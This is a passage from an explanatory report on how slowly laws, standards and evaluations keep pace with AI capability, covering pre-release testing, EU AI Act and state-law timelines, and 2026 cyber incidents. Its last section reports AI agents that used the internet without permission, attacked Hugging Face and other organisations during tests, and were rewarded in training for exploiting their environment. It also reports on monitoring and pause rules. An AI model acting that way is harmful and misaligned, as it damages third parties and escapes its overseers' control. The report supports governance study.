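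An interval in compute shrinks on the calendar as growth speeds up. If a developer tests after effective compute has multiplied by $k$, and effective compute multiplies by $g$ each year, the time between tests is

$$\text{interval in months} = 12 \times \frac{\log_{10} k}{\log_{10} g}.$$

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Months for a fourfold increase | Months for a sixfold increase |
|---|---|---|
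| 3.5 times | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| 10 times | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| 30 times | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| 80 times | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The last row uses the growth implied by METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If a full set of evaluations takes two months, it fills a little over a quarter of the time before the next fourfold step at tenfold growth, and more than half at 80-fold growth. At the faster rate, a developer whose evaluations took four months would have to begin a new round before finishing the last one.

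Fixed calendar intervals avoid that overlap but allow larger changes in ability between tests. In six months, effective compute grows by a factor of about 3.2 at the tenfold yearly rate and almost 9 at the 80-fold rate. At the faster rate, an overseer who relied on six-monthly reports would see more than twice the increase that Anthropic's old rule allowed. But that rule depended on developers' estimates of effective compute, and a new method such as reasoning can add more ability than they expected.

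### Testing by governments before release

A government gains time if it can test a model while the developer still controls who uses it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release. CAISI's tests focused on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

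President Trump added a separate process for models with advanced cyber capabilities on 2 June 2026. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests and agree a voluntary framework with companies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, who may receive it before the public does. The order explicitly bars using this process to create a mandatory licence.

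The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is enough for a standard time-horizon evaluation and some repeat runs. The biology laboratory trial needed eight weeks for its sessions alone, so even a 90-day limit would have left only about a month for recruitment and analysis. The time limit largely restricts testers to evaluations they have prepared in advance.

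Officials designed the framework in about two months, and companies at a White House meeting had agreed to it by early August. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that the administration did not plan to publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed in September that it was still unpublished. Outsiders therefore don't know the thresholds, the models or the partners who receive early access. Secrecy can stop attackers from learning about weaknesses and developers from training models for the tests. It also prevents hospitals and state governments from finding out whether the NSA has tested a model and from using the results.

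By November 2026, CAISI, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A longer testing period would be of limited use to an agency without enough staff to run the tests.

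A bill introduced on 10 November would require reviews of covered models and give the NSA 30 days for its evaluation, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, they could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That provision would prevent an understaffed agency from blocking a product indefinitely, but it would also allow the release of an untested model.

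In Britain, testing also depends on voluntary agreements. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the UK AI Security Institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that Anthropic had not explained why. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. A government spokesperson said the institute continued to work with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier.

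The institute confirmed part of the story in a letter that month, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. News reports also said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October, Britain's AI minister announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name every model, and The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* does not state whether Mythos 5.1 was being tested.

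*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute has built progressively harder cyber tests since 2023. Even well-prepared testers have to wait if they don't have access to a model, and this delay adds to the response time just as a slow test does.

### The evidence dilemma

Officials can act on early benchmark results, which may exaggerate a danger, or wait for studies that are more convincing but describe older models. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this the evidence dilemma. Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting can leave people unprotected.

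Models did very well on biology benchmarks in mid-2025, and an official who relied on those scores would probably have overestimated how much the models helped novices in a laboratory. The biology trial provided better evidence, but only in February 2026, when several stronger models were already in use. The trial found that the models it tested were of little help, but officials could not tell from it whether this was still true of the newer models.

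A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let $p$ be the probability that a capability is dangerous, $H$ the monthly harm from leaving it without a safeguard if it is, and $C$ the monthly cost of an unnecessary safeguard if it is not. Suppose a study takes $E$ months and then settles the question. Waiting for it has an expected cost of $pHE$, while using the safeguard during the study has an expected cost of $(1-p)CE$. Acting first is better when

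$$pH > (1-p)C.$$

If the chance of danger is one in ten, acting before the study ends makes sense when a month of danger would do more than nine times as much harm as a month of unnecessary protection. The length of the study cancels out of this comparison, so a slow evaluation does not by itself favour either choice, though it increases the harm from choosing wrongly. If the capability keeps improving during the study, the monthly harm from the danger rises, which strengthens the case for acting before the results arrive.

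The calculation assumes that people can remove the safeguard once a study shows it is unnecessary. A company can switch off a filter in a day, so it can act on fairly weak evidence. A statute is much harder to reverse. If legislators pass one too early, it may burden researchers for years, and it may address a danger that turns out to be minor while missing a more serious one. Legislators therefore have more reason than a company to wait for strong evidence, but they also take far longer to act once they have it.

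## How long laws, standards and international agreements take

Law and oversight tended to change more slowly than the technology they govern long before large language models existed. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem. The best-known collection of essays on it is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In his chapter, Marchant contrasts exponential growth in computing power with a legal system built on a static view of technology. He also presents evidence that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades. If he is right, the speed ratio would have risen even if technology had kept a constant pace.

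Andrew Askland writes in the book's introduction that if lawmakers wait until a technology is nearly ready for the market, engineers may have already settled its design and other industries may already depend on it. Lawmakers who follow a technology from the start also find it easier to understand.

But lawmakers who act early have a different problem, which the historian of science David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The evidence dilemma officials face over AI evaluations is a version of this problem.

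*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the dilemma is real but that societies often overcome it. Carmakers sold millions of polluting cars before governments made them cut emissions, and supporters of regulation usually failed in their first attempt or two. They began to succeed as the harm grew and engineers showed that controls were affordable. Tighter controls reduced estimated deaths from US coal-fired power stations from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, which also indicates how much harm the delay had caused.

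This kind of catching up was possible because the harms grew gradually, without sudden collapse or irreversible damage, and scientists understood how they arose. A new engine still emits familiar pollutants, so regulators can predict much of the harm from known chemistry. Nobody can predict a new AI model's abilities in that way, so evaluators have to test for them. The article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage, and general-purpose AI seems to fit that description.

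### Three kinds of delay

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides the delay into three parts. Observational lag is the time before officials can reliably see where people are using a technology and what it is doing. Institutional lag is the time between a verified signal and a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers or regions that lose out.

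Liu drew up this division for embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. In one of his examples, robots take over moving goods around a warehouse while people still pick and pack them. Everyone keeps their job, so the changes in the work and in the demand for labour don't appear in employment statistics. Observational lag also applies to chatbots and coding agents, since officials cannot respond to a change they have not seen, but it takes a different form because the important change may happen inside the company developing them, before release.

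The lags can also overlap, as when a region needs help before officials have finished measuring its losses. An agency may also respond quickly to the few cases that companies report but miss most others. Measuring only the delay would make that agency look better than it is, so Liu would also measure the share of deployments that the reports cover.

Under his most useful rule, the institutional lag ends when a government changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, starts a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count.

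### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how long each stage of a large law can take. It sets rules for AI systems based on their risks, with separate rules for general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series. Most of the dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

| Date | Stage | Months since previous stage | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | European Commission proposes the Act | – | 0 |
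| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 | 39 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring apply | 6 | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 6 | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can fine providers of those models | 12 | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit apply | 16 | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices apply | 8 | 87 |

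The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models until the Council and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations, so it is a poor starting point for timing those rules. Measured from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the duties took 32 months to apply and the power to impose fines took 44. For a climb in capability that took ten months, the speed ratios are 3.2 and 4.4. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in the year between the duties and the fines.

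During those twelve months, providers had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission could not yet fine providers that ignored the rules, though companies that expected fines the following year had some reason to comply.

The high-risk rules look even later, but many of them concern harms that spread as organisations adopt AI. An unfair recruitment system can reject large numbers of applicants only if many employers use it. On the US Census figures, the share of firms using AI would take about twelve years to rise from 10% to 90%, and would reach roughly a third by December 2027. Dividing a response time of 79 months by those twelve years gives a speed ratio of about 0.55. The rules could therefore still apply before most firms use AI, although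 European firms may adopt it at a different pace and some applicants will suffer unfair decisions before then.

Negotiation took 39 of the 79 months. Lawmakers then gave companies and national authorities 24 months to prepare and later added another 16, so about half of the delay came after the Act became law.

### Waiting for technical standards

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation that amended the Act, added the last 16 months. Its recitals, which set out the reasons for a law, attribute the extra time to delays in setting up national authorities and the late arrival of technical standards. A harmonised standard turns a broad legal duty into specific procedures, and a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the duty. Without standards, companies have to guess what regulators will accept.

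The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. The announcement came 41 months after the request and about 18 months after the first deadline.

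That standard, EN 18286:2026, covers only quality management. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), providers that follow it are presumed to comply with one article of the Act. In October 2026 the standards bodies were still working on the other standards, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The Commission points developers of those models to a voluntary Code of Practice instead, but following the code does not give them the same presumption.

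Lawmakers chose fixed start dates for the high-risk rules instead of letting them start whenever the standards were ready, and Legal 500 warns companies not to count on another extension. Fixed dates prevent a slow standards committee from postponing the law indefinitely, but they could also leave companies with binding duties before the standards that explain them are ready.

A faster process would also have drawbacks. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing drafts and letting more people comment would probably take longer, but these standards largely determine what the law means in practice. If the Commission hurried the work by leaving it to a few companies, those companies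 would in effect write their own rules.

### American states

US states have moved faster, with narrower laws. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Legislators introduced it in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June, the governor signed it in December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It will take 22 months to go from introduction to effect, including about three months in the legislature. Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026 and requires audits from 2028, at least 17 months later.

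An audit requirement probably needs more preparation than a duty to publish a document, because someone has to decide what auditors should check and auditors have to hire people who can check it. But if time horizons double every four months, they grow about nineteenfold in 17 months, so the auditors will examine very different models from those legislators had in mind.

California's timeline starts later than the EU's in that it leaves out an earlier, stronger bill, SB 1047. The legislature passed that bill in August 2024, less than seven months after its introduction, but Newsom vetoed it. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, California took almost two years to put a weaker measure into effect, and the legislature's procedures account for little of that time.

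### International action

Countries have a good reason to coordinate, because a model developed in one country can cause harm in another. But coordination requires governments with different priorities to negotiate, which can take a long time. In the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that coordination limits national sovereignty and leaves countries less room to try different rules.

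The United Nations has so far concentrated on evidence. Its member states agreed in September 2024 to set up an independent scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, and it published a preliminary report in July 2026, 22 months after the agreement. The panel assesses research and cannot impose duties on anyone. In Liu's terms, it may shorten the observational lag, but the institutional lag continues until a government acts on its findings.

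The United States and China moved faster but agreed on less. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American announcement called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports.

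Such a channel could save days or weeks in an emergency because officials would already know whom to call, but it does not limit what either country may build. If the two governments later want limits, they will have to negotiate them and find a way to check compliance, which will probably take much longer than announcing a dialogue.

### Speed and legal force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the clearest recent example of an agreement that was reached quickly but has no legal force. President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026, about eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).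 Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The testing framework under his June 2026 order is also voluntary, and it was ready within about two months.

Companies can make a voluntary promise quickly, partly because it leaves the hardest questions open. Legislators writing a binding rule have to define who it covers, set penalties and expect companies to challenge the wording in court, whereas a company that signs an accord can settle the details later or withdraw. By Liu's test, the accord does not end the institutional lag, though it could still do some good if the companies keep their promises. Auditors hired under it would also gain experience that could be useful for a later law.

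Some binding measures have been quick too. The Digital Omnibus added two bans to the AI Act, one on systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to agentliability-eu (2026), a website on AI liability. The bans applied from 2 December 2026, just over a year later, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

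William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the bans cover tools built to make the prohibited images, as well as general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such images and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A provider that merely forbids this use in its terms and conditions would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate.

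Lawmakers could act quickly because the AI Act already had a list of banned practices and a system of fines, which they only had to extend. It also helped that few people would publicly defend the products being banned, and that the package had a hard deadline, since the original high-risk rules would have started to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, best known for postponing other duties, entered into force six days before that, on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The bans were quick only when counted from the proposal, since people had been making fake sexual images with AI for years.

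Institutions have acted even faster in emergencies. In March 2021 the Commission proposed the EU's digital Covid certificate, which let people prove that they had been vaccinated, had tested negative or had recovered, and the regulation applied from 1 July, three and a half months later. The Commission proposed the AI Act to the same Parliament and Council five weeks after the certificate, and those negotiations took 39 months.

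The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and six months later a binding convention was in force that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. The Soviet government had not announced the accident until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. The explosion killed roughly 35 people within a short time, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites a projection of about 4,000 further early deaths from cancer.

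| Measure | Counted from | Until | Time | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Signing, September 2026 | 11 weeks | No |
| EU Covid certificate | Proposal, March 2021 | In effect, July 2021 | 3.5 months | Yes |
| Nuclear notification convention | Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | In force, October 1986 | 6 months | Yes |
| UN scientific panel | Creation, August 2025 | Preliminary report, July 2026 | 11 months | No |
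| California SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | In effect, January 2026 | 12 months | Yes |
| EU bans on sexual AI imagery | Proposal of the package, November 2025 | In effect, December 2026 | 12 months | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Introduction, March 2025 | In effect, January 2027 | 22 months | Yes |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Proposal of the Act, April 2021 | In effect, August 2025 | 51 months | Yes |

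The times in the table are measured from different starting points, so small differences between them mean little. The table also includes only measures that succeeded, not bills that legislators rejected or never voted on. It still shows that a binding measure need not take years. The fast ones were narrow, and most built on existing institutions. The Covid certificate was also easier to accept because it was initially set to last only one year.

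### Procedure and political choice

Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. On this account, the delay comes largely from how institutions work, and a legislature that cared more about AI would still be too late.

The opposing view is that delay reflects political choice as much as procedure. In the foreword to the 2011 book on the pacing problem, the philosopher Peter French wrote that institutions had been "unable or unwilling" to match the pace of technology. Institutions that are unable to act faster need different procedures or responses prepared in advance, but faster procedures would do little to make unwilling institutions act.

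The dates suggest that politics explains more of the delay than the word "cycle" implies. The EU's institutions passed the Covid certificate in weeks, one governor's veto delayed California's legislation by a year, and lawmakers deliberately chose most of the wait after the AI Act's adoption. Opponents of regulation also benefit from delay, because the longer a product is on sale, the more customers and jobs depend on it and the harder it becomes to control, as Collingridge described.

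Political disagreement explains only part of the delay. European governments wanted the AI standards and had set deadlines for them, but still waited 41 months for the first. Some of the time lawmakers spend negotiating is also useful. If the Council and Parliament had passed the Commission's 2021 text in three months, the AI Act would have had no chapter on general-purpose models. Procedure seems to take at least several months for a narrow binding rule and perhaps two years or more for a broad one, and political disagreement seems to account for much of the rest.

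In the fast examples, governments usually hurried because the harm was already visible. That may be acceptable when harm grows gradually, but the nuclear notification convention did not help the people who died at Chernobyl. If an AI capability goes from weak to dangerous in ten months, a legislature that waits for a comparable accident will act too late, even if it then responds within six months, which is fast for a legislature.

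### Rules that age while lawmakers write them

A rule that takes a long time to make can also be out of date by the time it takes effect. In Marchant's example from air pollution law, the US Congress tied the requirements for reducing ozone to a particular ozone standard, and the requirements no longer made sense when that standard changed. Congress could have foreseen this, because the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically.

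Thresholds in training compute are becoming outdated in a similar way. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so needs stricter oversight, if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Negotiators settled on that figure in December 2023. Compute was a sensible choice because developers can estimate it before they have a model to test.

The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If methods improve by a factor of $a$ each year, then after $t$ years a developer can match a model that once needed $C$ operations by using only

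$$C_t = \frac{C}{a^{t}}.$$

At the yearly gain of 2.5 to 3.3 times estimated earlier, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about 12 to 24 between December 2023 and August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. A model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would then have needed between 4·10^23 and 9·10^23 FLOP, far below the threshold.

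Before the Act entered into force, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had already outscored the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a science test. GPT-4 is above the Act's threshold, with estimated training compute of about 2·10^25 FLOP, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2 is well below it. Ranking models by training compute can therefore put them in the wrong order, although one science test does not show that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was the more dangerous model.

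Reasoning models add a different problem because a threshold based on training compute does not count the computation the models use when they answer, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Two copies of the same model have the same training compute even if one works a hundred times as long on each problem. Lawmakers could try to count this computation too, but it depends on how much customers are willing to spend, which nobody knows when training ends.

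The threshold still has some value because developers have kept increasing training compute, so the largest new models, which tend to be the most capable, are far above 10^25 FLOP. The models below the threshold are mostly smaller ones that reach a given level of capability later. That gives regulators time to learn from the large models first, but a smaller model may be just as useful to an attacker once it is good enough.

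Rules can also change without a new law. Askland discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi to let judges revise obsolete statutes, but notes that this would conflict with the role of judges in most civil-law countries, which include most of the EU. The AI Act instead lets the Commission change the compute threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and place an individual model under the stricter rules even if the model is below the threshold.

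These powers could cut a delay from years to months if the Commission knows about the model. Developers must notify it when a model reaches the threshold. To learn about a capable model below the threshold, the Commission depends on its own monitoring or a warning from someone else.

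## Cyber capability and the responses to it in 2026

Cybersecurity probably has better-dated evidence than any other field on both how fast AI capabilities change and how fast institutions respond. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes dated results from its hacking tests. In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests, and the companies and agencies running the tests published enough of the timelines to show where they lost time.

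### How fast cyber capability rose

AISI calculates time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software. Each task in its main set tests a narrow skill, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It reports the horizon at 80% success, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which means a 5.9-fold increase each year rather than a 2.8-fold one. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Two models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it is unclear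 whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

These models were also close to the limit of what the test could measure. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do.

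The AI Security Institute (AISI) also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to link many steps into a complete attack. In "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a corporate network and needs 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April AISI reported that Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 in May.

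Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better on this range. If both versions had the same true success rate, a gap of this size would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The evidence is better on AISI's second range, an attack on an industrial control system, which the newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version had not finished. An agency that tests a model only once, before its announcement, can miss an improvement like this.

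All-or-nothing scoring made the rise look more sudden here too. Between Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview, the average attempt got only six steps further through the 32-step attack, while the share of attempts that completed it rose from zero to three in ten. An overseer who counted only completed attacks would have had no warning before April.

An attacker can also get further with the same model by paying for more computation. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in each attempt, without levelling off. A full attempt at the corporate network with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

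No model could complete AISI's expert-level cyber tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Anthropic restricted access to the model, but OpenAI reached the same level almost at once. In a later AISI comparison, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a negligible difference, while GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

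### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties the safeguards a model requires to its level of dangerous capability. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The next level, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

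On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the night before after several days of tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the level on 1 September, and the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. Irregular, a security firm that tested the model with OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

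The first High model came nearly seven months before the first Critical one. This interval is useful for planning because it shows how long OpenAI had between needing one set of safeguards and needing a stronger one. It isn't strictly a transition time, because the two levels are not success rates on one task.

The High level did not work well as a trigger. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts had accused OpenAI in February of failing to add safeguards that the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), which this model had not shown. By July, OpenAI's agents had reportedly operated on their own for days during the Hugging Face attack. When a trigger has a second, loosely defined condition, people argue about whether it has been met while the capability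 continues to grow.

OpenAI acted sooner on the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls as soon as it could no longer rule out that level, which it confirmed 25 days later.

### Noticing and deciding in the Hugging Face case

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The dates below come mainly from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and the information about earlier warnings comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

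| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission during tests |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity |
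| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents carried out the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |

OpenAI noticed what its agents had done nine days after the attack's peak began. Hugging Face responded faster, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement when it disclosed it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

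The delay before the attack came instead from a decision by OpenAI's staff, who had noticed the agents' behaviour in late May. On 27 June they traced an alert to it but let the evaluation continue. Stopping it in the next two weeks might have prevented the attack. OpenAI later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because many security alerts turn out to be harmless. Better detection alone would still not have solved the problem, because the people who saw the alert had the power to stop the evaluation and chose not to.

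OpenAI has since changed the rule for such decisions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Under this rule, staff would probably have had to pause the evaluation after the June alert, because the agents were doing something unauthorised.

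The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. A rule that favours stopping will also interrupt harmless research more often. The extra computing and interruptions are easier to justify when a wrong decision can damage another company within days.

Governments played little part in the immediate response. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a model is on the market, and the main model in this attack was an internal prototype. In the United States, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in late August, about five weeks after OpenAI's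 admission. State officials could act that quickly because they already had investigative powers. An investigation may eventually lead to a binding measure, but a subpoena alone does not protect anyone from further attacks.

### Other incidents

AISI, a government body, had a similar failure at almost the same time. During a cyber evaluation it ran between 25 and 28 July, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Most of them involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI's security team received an alert on the morning of 28 July, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. It found no evidence that the actions caused harm, partly because a human reviewer had blocked the most serious attempt.

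AISI stopped very quickly, within an hour, but it had been slower to reconsider the risk beforehand. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, which it considered an acceptable risk with older models, and its *Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. AISI also had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made since the incident and the work that remained. An agency with expert staff and full control of its own tests therefore needed about two months to put part of a lasting response in place.

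In a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, an AI agent gained access on 18 June. The incident was discovered in August, at least six weeks later, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, at least ten days after the discovery.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). This was two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, and Meta also reported break-ins by its models in the weeks after the attack. One company's incident may have prompted others to search their own records, in which case the disclosure dates are weak evidence of how well each company's routine monitoring worked.

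OpenAI's continuing review has led it to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, so the incidents with published timelines are a small and probably unusual sample. Averages based on known cases will also tend to understate how long it takes to notice an incident, because they exclude incidents that remain undiscovered.

### Pauses and restarts

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI barred its frontier models from any run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI described this pause afterwards, in its 18 August announcement, so it took less time to act than the 29 days between discovery and announcement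 suggest. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place.

Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Neither company stopped all its research. If cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, a two-week pause that stops all progress delays growth by a tenth of a doubling, assuming the company doesn't catch up afterwards. The pauses were more useful for giving engineers time to make repairs than for slowing capability growth.

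Security repairs fix only part of the problem. OpenAI's investigation found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, so the behaviour could recur wherever a barrier was weak. Retraining a model takes longer than closing a gap in a network, and the result is harder to verify. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into forbidden systems in 56% of trials and Astra in none.

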